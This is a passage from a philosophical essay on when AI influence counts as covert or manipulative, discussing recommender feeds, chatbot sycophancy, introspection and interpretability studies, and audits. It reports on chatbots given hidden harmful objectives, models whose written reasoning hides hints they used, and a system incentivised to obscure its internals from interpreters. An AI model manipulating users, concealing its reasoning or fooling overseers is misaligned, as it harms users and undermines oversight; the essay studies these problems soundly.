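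The standard theories of conditionals disagree about such cases. According to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. Suppose two worlds in which the viewer is fully aware are tied for most like ours, and she disapproves in only one of them. Lewis's theory requires her to disapprove in both, so it is false that she would disapprove, and the influence is not covert. Stalnaker's theory uses a single closest world, and when nothing settles which world that is, the conditional is neither true nor false.

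Stalnaker's result fits this viewer better. Under Lewis's rule, ties go in the company's favour only because the definition mentions disapproval. If we had defined an influence as covert unless the person would approve of it, the same tie would have gone against the company.

Some indeterminacy is tolerable. Nobody rejects the concept of baldness because it leaves some heads unclassified. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of fair, true descriptions that a person could grasp. A natural rule is then

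$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{covert} & \text{if she would disapprove under every } K \in \mathcal{K} \\ \text{not covert} & \text{if she would disapprove under no } K \in \mathcal{K} \\ \text{indeterminate} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where she is in fact aware of none of them. Someone who objects to the feed however we describe it gets a definite verdict, and so does someone who never objects. But the rule leaves it open which descriptions are fair, and for the evening feed a great deal could depend on that.

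### Suppositions that could not be true

On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories, a conditional that begins with an impossible supposition is trivially true, because there is no possible world in which the supposition holds and the rest fails. So if nobody could possibly be aware of $K$, it is true that the viewer would disapprove if she were aware of it. She also isn't aware of $K$, so the test classes the influence as covert.

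On the standard semantics, the definition still gives a verdict when awareness of $K$ is impossible, but the verdict is worthless. A mathematics tutoring program with an equally ungraspable mechanism would also count as covert, even if its pupils were grateful for it. For the same trivial reason, it would be true that the pupils would approve if they were fully aware. We could require that awareness of $K$ be possible, but then every influence that nobody could ever understand would count as not covert, which is worse. Some philosophers, including Daniel Nolan, deny that all such conditionals are trivially true, and use impossible worlds to distinguish true ones from false ones. We would still have to work out how a viewer would feel in a world where she had grasped something ungraspable.

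It is easy to exaggerate how often this happens. No viewer could hold a large model's weights in mind, but a person with a good enough memory to do so is logically possible. The viewer has such a memory in some possible worlds, so the conditional isn't trivial, although it is about someone who hardly resembles her.

Some versions of $K$ are impossible to know. People often resent an influence partly because they didn't know about it, which is a reason to include the viewer's ignorance in the full story. But she can't learn how the feed affects her and at the same time learn that she doesn't know how it does. We can avoid this contradiction by having an informed version of the viewer judge the situation of the actual, uninformed one.

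### The precedent of full information about one's own good

Philosophers of well-being adopted the same device decades ago and still argue about it. Full-information accounts hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Her actual wants aren't enough, because she may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. On Peter Railton's account, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you, looking at your actual situation, would want you to want. The disapproval test has the same structure but concerns one influence rather than a whole life.

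The best-known critics are David Sobel and Connie Rosati. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel questioned whether anyone could be informed enough to compare the lives open to them. Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument. If knowing a life means having lived it, the informed person could live the possible lives one after another, but each would affect how she experiences the next. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts may conflict, and nothing settles which is right. A viewer comparing a winter with the feed to a winter without it would have the same trouble on a small scale.

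Norlin (1995) reviews Rosati's paper and describes two of its arguments. The first is that you might not care what your informed self wants. A tactless person's informed self must be able to empathise with her friends to understand how much she hurts them. The tactless person can't empathise with them, so she may be no more moved by her informed self's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. The second argument is that a fully informed self may be incoherent. Someone who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would have to be so changeable that no personality remained to prefer either.

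Shemmer accepts that full information, as philosophers usually state it, puts a person in an impossible position. He also imagines an informed version of you who converts to a religion, which the information permits but doesn't require. That version may want you to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for you to do so.

These criticisms are most damaging to the description by weights. A viewer who could understand the whole ranking model would have a mind unlike any human's. Whether she was appalled by the feed or delighted by the engineering, her reaction would tell us little about the woman who actually watches it.

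The replies mostly recommend a weaker information requirement. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know about one's options. If it means everything a person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. Gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring a procedure that never errs, which no moral system could satisfy. He also quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy, who suggests that a more modest information condition might escape the objections. Anton Tupa, whose thesis Gwern discusses, doubts that evaluating a life requires knowing what it is like from the inside. If Tupa is right, a viewer can judge the gloom from a description without living through both winters.

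In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her present motives. A viewer might want to base her view of the economy on evidence and know that she often doesn't. If her informed self objected to the feed on those grounds, it would be appealing to something she already cares about.

A person may also approve of an influence because it has changed her. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post on using what better-informed people would want as a guide for AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. By the same reasoning, if a viewer approves of her gloom after a winter of videos, her approval shouldn't settle whether the gloom was acceptable. Her values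 from before the winter are a better guide, although they have no special authority if the feed taught her something true in the meantime.

When a person's informed selves disagree, Yudkowsky prefers to use a kind of parliament, an idea he credits to Nick Bostrom. A commenter asks why a vote should settle disagreements within one person when we don't accept a vote as the solution to disagreements between people. A comment on Gwern's post suggests instead that two lives are incomparable when some informed selves would recommend one and others the other. Applied to covertness, that view would make it indeterminate in such cases whether an influence is covert.

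### Coarser descriptions

Sobel's 2009 paper suggests how much a person needs to know. He rejects Enoch's claim that improving someone's information makes sense only if there is an independent right answer to track. To find out which flavour of ice cream you like best, you might cleanse your palate between tastes and vary the order, so that you respond to what each flavour is really like. You would do this even though only your own liking makes one your favourite. Sobel thinks full-information accounts idealise people for the same reason.

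If that is also the point of full awareness, $K$ should correct any mistaken belief about the influence that would affect the person's reaction. It needn't include the model's weights, just as a taster needn't know the chemistry of vanilla. A coarse description is enough if no fuller description the person could understand would reverse her reaction.

Two viewers who read about the measured effect might need different information to judge the feed. One objects to any product that shifts its users' mood without telling them. The measured effect is enough for her, and no discovery about topics, order or pacing would change her mind. The other objects only if the feed exploited his fear of losing his job, and not if it informed him about real layoffs. The measured effect doesn't settle the question for him, and the content pattern probably doesn't either. He can't judge the feed without knowing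 the mechanism by which the videos changed people, which is still unknown.

The weakness in the original argument is the assumption that a person has to know the mechanism before she can have an informed reaction. Many objections don't depend on the mechanism, and for those that do, a partial account is often enough. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports that the models swayed people more by making alternatives look worse than by praising the sponsored products. A shopper can decide whether she minds that without learning how a neural network produced the sentences.

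Coarse descriptions leave some room for abuse. A company could truthfully tell viewers that its feed "learns what you like to watch" and report that nobody minded. The description fails the condition, because many of the same people would object if they heard about the gloom. But nobody can show that it fails unless someone has measured the gloom.

### Training a system not to be covert

In an online discussion of manipulation by recommenders, one participant denied that a recommender could coherently optimise against "covert" content. They argued that anything can appeal to someone's biases and emotions, so any classification of content as covert would be subjective or depend on arbitrary social norms. Another participant replied that a recommender can use covert means without being optimised to do so, because they may be the easiest way to get reward and nobody has optimised it to avoid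 them.

Covertness can vary from person to person and still be coherent. Peanuts are dangerous only to some people, and there are still facts about who is allergic. The test already allows for this variation by including the person $p$. The reply is also correct about how covert influence could arise, since the evening feed's training didn't penalise gloom.

The objection is stronger as a point about training. To train a system to avoid covert influence, developers need a signal they can compute, and they can't compute how viewers would react to a description that nobody has written. Byrnes has a similar worry about a proposal to define manipulation as pushing a person away from what an idealised copy of them would conclude with unlimited time to reflect, and counselling as pushing them towards it. He thinks the proposal is worth considering, but has no idea what reward or training environment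 would produce an AI motivated to counsel people in this sense rather than manipulate them. A concept can be well defined and still be useless as a training target. Developers could penalise a measured effect such as gloom, but only after someone had thought to measure it.

### Whose disapproval counts

When an influence shows up only in averages, whoever applies the test has to decide whose reaction to use. Suppose 30 percent of the feed's ten million viewers would object to the measured effect if they read a fair description of it, and the other 70 percent would not.

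If each viewer's own reaction counts, the same feed is covert for three million people and not for the other seven million. The formula implies this reading, which suits a concept meant to protect individuals. It is awkward for a company that has to choose one ranking model for everybody, though the company could let objectors switch the ranking off. If the majority's reaction counts, the feed is covert for no one, and three million people have no grounds for complaint about an influence they would reject. The majority result is also sensitive to wording, because a description that led another quarter of all viewers to object would reverse it.

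A representative body could be a panel of randomly chosen viewers who spend some weeks hearing from researchers. They could take in a more detailed $K$ than most people have time for, and consider several descriptions before reacting to any. Shemmer's condition gives some support for this, since the panel could be the trusted party that understands the matter on a viewer's behalf. But a viewer may disagree with the panel without being wrong about what she minds. The panel is therefore better suited to deciding whether a practice is acceptable than whether an influence was covert for a particular person.

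Under every option, the influence could distort the judgments used to assess it. Byrnes considers having AI systems learn which interactions are good from the judgments of people in general or of the person concerned, but worries that those judgments could gradually shift. If a feed makes a whole population gloomier, a panel drawn from that population may think the gloom is reasonable. People who had never used the feed would be better judges, though the people around them may have made them gloomier too.

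An individual viewer who learns that there is a 1 percent chance the feed changed her answer about the economy has learned little about the economy itself. She should look at her reasons for expecting a downturn, and if they are good, she can keep her view.

As a reason to object, 1 percent is less trivial than it sounds. If she holds a hundred opinions and there is an independent 1 percent chance for each that the feed is responsible for it, the probability that it is responsible for at least one is

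$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and she has no way of telling which. She might reasonably feel differently about that than about one survey answer.

But she would be objecting to being exposed to that risk, not to a known change in herself. A diner can likewise object to a kitchen that drugs one meal in a hundred, even if her own was probably fine. If the influence $I$ in the test means exposure to the ranking, the 1 percent is enough for a verdict. But the same verdict applies to viewers whose answers the feed never changed, so the test no longer identifies the people the feed has affected.

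### Which diagnosis fits which case

Whether an influence is covert has an answer, though an unknown one, when people's reactions depend on an undiscovered fact that could be stated in plain words. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o was an example before anyone noticed the flattery. The pattern was already in the answers, and users could easily have said what they thought of it if someone had pointed it out.

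People can judge an influence from a coarser description, without knowing the mechanism, when researchers have measured its effect and people's objections don't depend on its cause. For example, X's users can decide whether they object to a feed that shifts people's political attitudes in a conservative direction, even though nobody can fully explain how it does so. But a user who would object only if X's owner had intended the shift can't decide until they know whether it was intended.

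Whether an influence is covert is indeterminate when people judge the influence differently under equally fair descriptions, and this can remain true after the engineers have learned everything they want to know. Such indeterminacy is likely for mild, partly beneficial effects, such as when a feed makes people both gloomier and better informed. More research may even increase it by adding to the true things people could be told about the influence.

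The impossible supposition arises mostly from setting $K$ too high. Full awareness is impossible if it has to include the viewer's own ignorance, and impossible in a looser sense if it has to include every weight, since no human could know them all. In both cases it makes sense to choose a different $K$, because nobody needs such knowledge to mind what a feed does to them.

For the evening feed, the answer differs between viewers. If a viewer objects to any unannounced effect on their mood, running the experiment would settle whether the influence is covert. For viewers who care how the feed produces the gloom, that remains unknown until someone finds out how, and it may be indeterminate even then.

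## Whether the missing knowledge can be produced

The evening feed's engineers don't know how it makes viewers gloomy, but they could try to find out. They could examine the trained model's internal workings, or run experiments on users without looking inside the model. If the system uses language, they could also ask it how it influences people. These methods provide different parts of the missing knowledge, often to different people.

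### Asking the system

Unlike the feed's ranking model, which only outputs scores, a chatbot can at least answer questions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, depends in part on what a model can tell about itself. Anthropic calls it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is attempting to influence someone in ways it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or in ways it expects would upset the person if they learned about them.

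The part about upsetting the person is close to the counterfactual-disapproval test, except that the influencer applies it and has to predict the person's reaction. Anthropic's account of deception has a similar structure, covering false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening.

This rule is sensible for influence that a model plans. A model about to invent a deadline to hurry a customer has something specific to be uncomfortable disclosing. But the rule assumes that the model can tell when and how it is trying to influence someone. If training has produced a habit of flattery that the model's account of its own behaviour leaves out, the model could apply the rule to every reply and find nothing to disclose. Anthropic also wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but whether any model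 achieves this is an empirical question.

Some evidence is encouraging. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) trained language models to give particular weights to different attributes when making decisions, then asked them to report the weights. The reports were accurate, and further training improved them, even for other kinds of decisions. But a model might pass this test by recalling a stored fact about itself, without monitoring the decision as it happens.

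In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to test monitoring directly by altering a model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. He recorded the activations for a text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and related the thought to loudness or shouting. It reported this at the start of its answer, before it had written anything from which it could have worked this out. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable but thinks it may improve in more capable models.

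Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models in such experiments notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when they offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on the Claude models Lindsey used. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to introspection, finding that changes to a model's internal state cause changes in its reports even when the visible text stays the same.

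A model may also contain information that it can't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to answer the same question. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time when the researchers altered activations at the network's first layer, but only 37.7 percent of the time when they did so a few layers later.

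Results are worse when models are asked to explain their ordinary behaviour, which none of these experiments did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. Models used the hints, but their written reasoning acknowledged them in only a minority of cases, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment never mentioned position. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models reported less discomfort with a task after using a tool that was described as bringing relief, although it did not change the task.

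If a future model could report on itself perfectly, it could tell users, when asked, what it was aiming at and which features of its replies served that aim. It still couldn't report the route its influence took or the effect it had, because those depend on what happens in the user. A chatbot doesn't observe what someone believes a month after a conversation, or how opinion has shifted across millions of users.

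### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers don't rely on the model's own account. One common method looks for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some trait, such as sycophancy. The researchers collect sycophantic and frank answers from the model, record its activations $h$ at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{sycophantic}} - \bar{h}_{\text{frank}}$$

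They then check whether activations in new conversations lie further along $v$ when the answer is sycophantic. If so, they replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model writes. If $v$ contributes to sycophancy, the answers should become more sycophantic when $\alpha$ is positive and less so when it is negative.

The intervention is necessary because a network can contain information that it does not use. Rubin and colleagues also applied their probe to an untrained network with random weights, which had not learned to use information about the altered sentence. The probe still found that sentence 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when they shuffled the labels.

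Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and found a direction for sycophancy in each of two open models. Adding the direction made the models more sycophantic. The researchers could also use it to identify training data likely to have the same effect, which gave them partial knowledge of the trait's origin. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other work that traced sycophancy to the late layers of a network, where deference to the user overrode facts the model had learned.

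Users could judge that last finding for themselves. It fits in a short sentence, "It had the right answer but agreed with you anyway," and someone who forgives a chatbot for not knowing the answer might well object to this.

The difficulty with the evening feed is choosing what to look for. Engineers could collect line-ups with and without alarming news and search for a matching direction in the model's activations, but only if they already suspected that alarming news played a role. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, split the activations into thousands of candidate features without starting from a named concept. Somebody then has to look at the inputs that activate each feature and work out what they have in common, and there may be no word for it.

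Developers may also spoil the method by training on what they find. In a forum post on incentives, Ward, Everitt and colleagues imagine people who examine a system's internals, discover that it is planning to manipulate them, and adjust its reward in response. The reward then depends on how the internals are interpreted, which gives the system an incentive to fool the interpreter by obscuring its internal workings. A ranking model that predicts minutes watched has no such incentive as long as nobody uses interpretability in its training.

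Interpretability mainly provides knowledge of outputs and origin, and it requires the model's weights and the skill to study them. Neither the model's internals nor its code shows how viewers respond.

### Teaching people what a machine has learned

Inside a model, developers may find concepts that no human has thought of. Lisa Schut and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, to test whether people could learn such concepts. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept a candidate concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from a large collection of human games.

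Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers taught them almost entirely by example, without defining any concept in words.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It is still good evidence that people can sometimes acquire machine knowledge. But the players were among the best in the world, and the researchers had discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same positions. If an equally subtle concept explained the gloom, a few media researchers might learn to recognise depressing line-ups at a glance without being able to tell viewers what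 they were seeing. Viewers would then have to trust the experts' judgment, as Shemmer's condition allows.

The chess researchers could also measure success by comparing the grandmasters' moves with AlphaZero's. But someone learning to recognise depressing line-ups would need a trial on real viewers to find out whether she was right.

Learned strategies for influencing people are closer to the present problem. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan built several in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices. They then used the adversary on real people.

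In one task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares in the hope of a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay out, and it had to assign the same number of rewards to both over the whole game. Its goal was to get people to choose a particular square, and they did so about 70 percent of the time. Nobody had written its strategy, but the researchers could partly reconstruct it from its behaviour. The adversary tended to assign the other square's rewards to rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person seldom collected them.

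Someone who had played the game could understand that sentence and decide whether she minded. But the researchers knew the adversary's goal, and the adversary had only a few possible moves in each round. Nobody gave a video feed the goal of making people gloomy, and because it chooses from millions of videos, there is far more to reconstruct.

Later work suggests that effective strategies needn't be obscure. Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein (2025) held a competition to design reward schedules for a similar task, and the schedule that steered people best came from a quantitative model of how people choose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study in which chatbots with hidden objectives pushed people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. Many such tactics already have names, like flattery and false authority, so their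 victims could understand a description of them.

### Measuring from outside

In an audit, researchers study what a system shows people without looking at how it works inside. They can create accounts that differ in only one respect and compare their feeds, or collect the feeds of volunteers. Both methods show what the system outputs, but not whether the outputs change anybody. Accounts run by software have no moods to change, and volunteers who see more alarming news may have been gloomier to begin with.

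Randomised trials can measure the average effect of an AI system on people without any knowledge of the model's activations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 people in total. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were afterwards more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

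Trials can also show which outputs contribute to an effect. The evening feed's company could randomly assign some viewers to a version that shows the same stories about layoffs early in the evening instead of at the end. If the gloom disappeared among those viewers, the order would be part of the cause, and the engineers would have learned something about the mechanism without examining the model's internals.

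Detecting the feed's total effect of half a percentage point requires about 157,000 viewers in each group. If the order accounts for half of that effect, detecting its contribution takes four times as many, or about 630,000 per group. With ten million viewers, the company could run about seven such comparisons on separate groups, or more if it varied several features independently among the same viewers. But someone still has to think of the features to vary and the effects to measure. If the company measured only satisfaction, it would not discover that a feed people enjoyed was also making them gloomier.

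The result of a trial is easy to explain to users, unlike a direction in a model's activations, because a finding such as "this feed makes people slightly gloomier about the economy" needs no technical background. The main problem for outsiders who want to run trials is access. They can pay volunteers to change their settings, as Gauthier and colleagues did with users of X, but only the company can test a new ranking on everyone.

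### Showing users the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested what happens when users receive this kind of knowledge in the middle of a conversation. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had given the chatbot a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing people towards risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, an interface called DISARM warned about half of the participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged each manipulative reply. Anyone who opened a tagged reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them, and the hidden incentive behind it.

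Without the interface, people moved an average of 15.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, towards the belief the chatbot promoted. With it, they moved 3.3 points, 78 percent less. The warnings about biased autocomplete had produced no comparable reduction. One possible reason is that DISARM marked each use of a tactic as it occurred, which gave people Bovens's token transparency, while the autocomplete warnings described the bias only in general terms. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

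The experiment had no group that saw vague or mistaken tags, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from accurate explanations and how much from repeated reminders not to trust the chatbot. People with the interface also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable. That was appropriate here, but the same tags on an honest chatbot's replies might have turned people against good advice. Explanations of influence also influence people, so someone has to check them too.

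The researchers had instructed the chatbot to choose at most one tactic and one incentive before writing each reply, and DISARM's tags displayed that choice. They had also tried to identify tactics from the text of the conversation alone. When two of them labelled 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated classifier's agreement with either of them was no higher than 0.11. Outside the laboratory, a manipulative chatbot won't usually disclose its plan, and the ranking model behind the evening feed doesn't make a plan that could be displayed.

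More detail didn't always help users. In preliminary interviews, 12 people, all university-educated, made little use of a panel listing every tactic and incentive because they found it overwhelming. They preferred a short tag with the explanation one click away. An interface for the general public may therefore have to leave out much of what the experts know.

### When disclosure changes the system

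Companies may also respond to transparency by changing what they do. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, analyse a mathematical model of a shopping platform that sells two products and earns more from one of them. The platform can predict which product suits each shopper, and it uses an algorithm to choose which one she sees first. Some shoppers always buy the first product they see. Others may spend time or effort looking at the second. The platform can't tell the two groups apart.

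An example with made-up numbers shows how transparency can do harm. Suppose the more profitable product, A, suits 60 of every 1,000 shoppers. It is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while product B is worth 0.5 to everyone. Looking at the second product lowers a shopper's net benefit by 0.2. Half of the time, shoppers can tell from A's reviews whether it suits them. A fifth of shoppers never look past the first product.

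If the algorithm is secret, the platform does best by showing A first to everyone. Shoppers then learn nothing from A's position, and those who never look further get an average value of 0.06.

If shoppers know the algorithm, the platform does better with a different one. It shows B first to all 60 shoppers whom A suits and to 40 of the others, and shows A first to the remaining 900. A shopper who sees B first can now infer that there is a 60 percent chance that A suits her. That makes it just worth looking further, and she then buys A unless the reviews rule it out. Sales of A rise from 224 to 244 per 1,000 shoppers. But those who never look further now see A first only when it doesn't suit them, so their average value is

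$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.05$$

which is less than before.

Transparency doesn't always have this result. Boleslavsky and colleagues find that transparency helps consumers when the more profitable product has a moderate chance of suiting them, because the platform then uses that product's position to show that it is a good match. If the platform can send recommendations separately from the order of products, it puts the information in the recommendations and shows the more profitable product first to everyone, which leaves consumers no better off than under secrecy.

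In the model, shoppers understand the algorithm exactly and the platform designs it knowing how they will react. Neither is true of the evening feed, whose engineers couldn't exploit an effect they don't know about. If the engineers discovered what causes the gloom and published it, they would be in a similar position to the platform and might change the ranking in response. But the counterfactual-disapproval test depends on how people would react to an influence if they learned about it and it stayed the same. Viewers' reactions to a changed feed wouldn't show what they would have thought of the old one.

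## Tests of manipulation that do not need the mechanism

People may never find out what about the evening feed's ranking makes viewers gloomy. If they don't, the counterfactual-disapproval test may give no result, because it depends on how people would react if they knew. Other tests depend on different facts, such as what effect the system has or what its developers trained it to do.

A useful test must also clear harmless systems, such as the mathematics tutoring program. Suppose a school uses a tutor that its developers trained to raise pupils' end-of-term exam scores. In a randomised trial, its pupils did clearly better than those who followed the textbook's order, but neither the developers nor the teachers can say why.

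### Approval of the measured effects

The simplest alternative is to tell people what the system does to them and ask whether they approve. Let $E$ be a fair description of the effects that trials have measured. An influence is covert if the person does not know $E$ and would disapprove of the influence if they learned it. This is the disapproval test with $K = E$. A company can carry it out because $E$ fits in a sentence or two. For example, it could tell viewers that the feed increases pessimism about the economy by half a percentage point and see how many object.

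Patients already give consent of this kind. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends accurate AI systems that doctors cannot explain, arguing that much of medicine is no better understood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* repeats two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, London also points to treatments that doctors adopted based on causal theories that later proved wrong. He concludes that careful trials are often a better guide than the theories meant to explain their results.

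If a patient can consent to lithium by learning what it does, perhaps a viewer can consent to the feed in the same way, though the comparison suits the tutor better. Pupils use the tutor to learn mathematics, just as patients take lithium to steady their moods. Viewers don't watch the feed to become gloomier, so the gloom is more like an undisclosed side effect.

The results of drug trials also stay valid for longer than measurements of a feed's influence. Lithium stays the same, while the company keeps retraining its ranking model and the videos change every night. A viewer who accepted the effect of half a percentage point measured last winter has therefore not accepted whatever effect the feed has this winter. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out a similar rebuttal, that people often expect a drug to work outside the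 trial as it did inside, but a learned model may perform much worse even at another hospital in the same city. Influence seems to vary from place to place too. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and found significant differences between countries and between topics.

The most important difference between influence and drugs is that people care how someone changed their mind, whereas few patients care which chemical pathway a drug acts on, except as a clue to its effects. The DeepMind study distinguishes process harm, in which an influence subverts a person's reasoning whatever the result, from outcome harm, in which the person ends up with a belief or decision that is bad for them. The researchers counted manipulative cues in the model's messages to study process harm, and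 measured changes in what people believed and did as a stand-in for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how successful the influence was. The size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to how a system produced it, and someone who accepts the effect may still have reason to object to the process.

By this test, the feed is covert for viewers who don't know about the gloom and would mind it if they did. The tutor passes easily if the trial measured only exam scores, which is a reason to measure other effects too. If its pupils also came to dislike mathematics, $E$ has to include that, and some parents might change their answer.

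### Wishes before the change and approval after it

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like to change. Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take their answers into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The verdict then depends on what people say they want, but a platform has a conflict of interest if its users say they want to spend less time there.

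Neither answer is reliable by itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates why with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now gives each exposure to conspiracy theories a score of −100. Once he believes them, he gives each further exposure +100. If each exposure counts as Bob rates it at the time, three of them add up to

$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$$

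so the system does well by converting him. If only Bob's final opinion counts, his original objection has no weight at all, and converting him pays even if the system has only one step in which to act. The paper calls this "carte blanche" for influence. It also points out that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade or flatter them.

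Relying only on initial wishes protects Bob, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. Another character in the paper, Derek, has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

The paper's own proposal gives every version of the person a veto. Let $\theta$ be a state of mind that the person could come to have, and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ the total value of policy $\pi$ as judged from that state. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

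$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $\pi_{noop}$ is again the policy of doing nothing. Both Bobs would have to prefer the system to its absence, and they don't. The drawback is that when a person's possible selves disagree enough, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

Suppose the company asks viewers in October whether they would like to be more pessimistic about the economy by March. Most would probably say no, or only if the economy warrants it. In March, the gloomier viewers may say that they have simply become realistic. If both answers have to be favourable, the feed fails the test. It might still pass the formal version, which compares the whole feed with no feed. A viewer who loves her evening videos could prefer having them, gloom included, in both October and March. Comparing the feed with a similar one that doesn't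 cause gloom would be more informative, but nobody knows how to build one.

The October question also assumes that someone already suspects an effect on people's economic outlook. Nobody would think to ask otherwise.

The tutor passes the test if the pupil wants to do well in mathematics and is glad afterwards that she did. A ten-year-old who doesn't want to learn fractions, but is grateful at twenty, gives the same pair of answers as Bob. We usually side with the twenty-year-old because we think knowing fractions is good for her. Her approval alone can't be the reason, since the tutor helped produce it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* describes a more extreme hypothetical case, in which an AI system persuades its users that bypassing their reason is a legitimate form of persuasion. Designers should not revise their idea of manipulation just because those users don't complain.

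### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, looks at why a manipulator chose a particular means of influence. On his account, an influence is manipulative if two conditions hold:

1. It aims at a particular goal.
2. The aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of means.

Manipulation does not have to involve anything hidden or false. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters good arguments only because she has worked out that good arguments will win the election. She would have lied if lies had polled better. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters even though her arguments are good.

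Klenk's account doesn't require a manipulator to have intentions, because a function can take the place of an aim. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whether or not any designer meant to trap them. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of holding people's attention. It may offer someone an extremist video because people tend to watch it, regardless of whether that person has any reason to watch it.

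The evening feed meets both conditions. Its function is to increase minutes watched, and the videos it shows are not chosen to give viewers reasons. We can establish this from the training objective alone, without knowing how the ranking works.

But that verdict concerns the time people spend watching. Klenk excludes purely accidental influence, and nobody trained the feed to make people gloomy. If gloomy viewers watch for longer, the gloom may be one of the ways the feed fulfils its function, and the account covers it. If the gloom is only a by-product, the feed manipulates people into watching and makes them gloomy by accident. The feed is manipulative on Klenk's account in both cases, but whether making people gloomy is also manipulation remains unsettled.

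The tutor is a harder case. Its function is to raise exam scores, and it chose its order of exercises because that order raised them. On a strict reading of the account, this is manipulation, as is any teacher's use of a method only because it works. A defender could reply that understanding mathematics consists largely in seeing reasons, such as why a proof is valid. If the exam tests understanding, then part of the function of a system trained to raise scores is to reveal reasons. But this defence fails if the tutor has instead learned to drill pupils until they recognise the standard questions without understanding the answers. So the verdict depends on what the exam measures, which the school can check.

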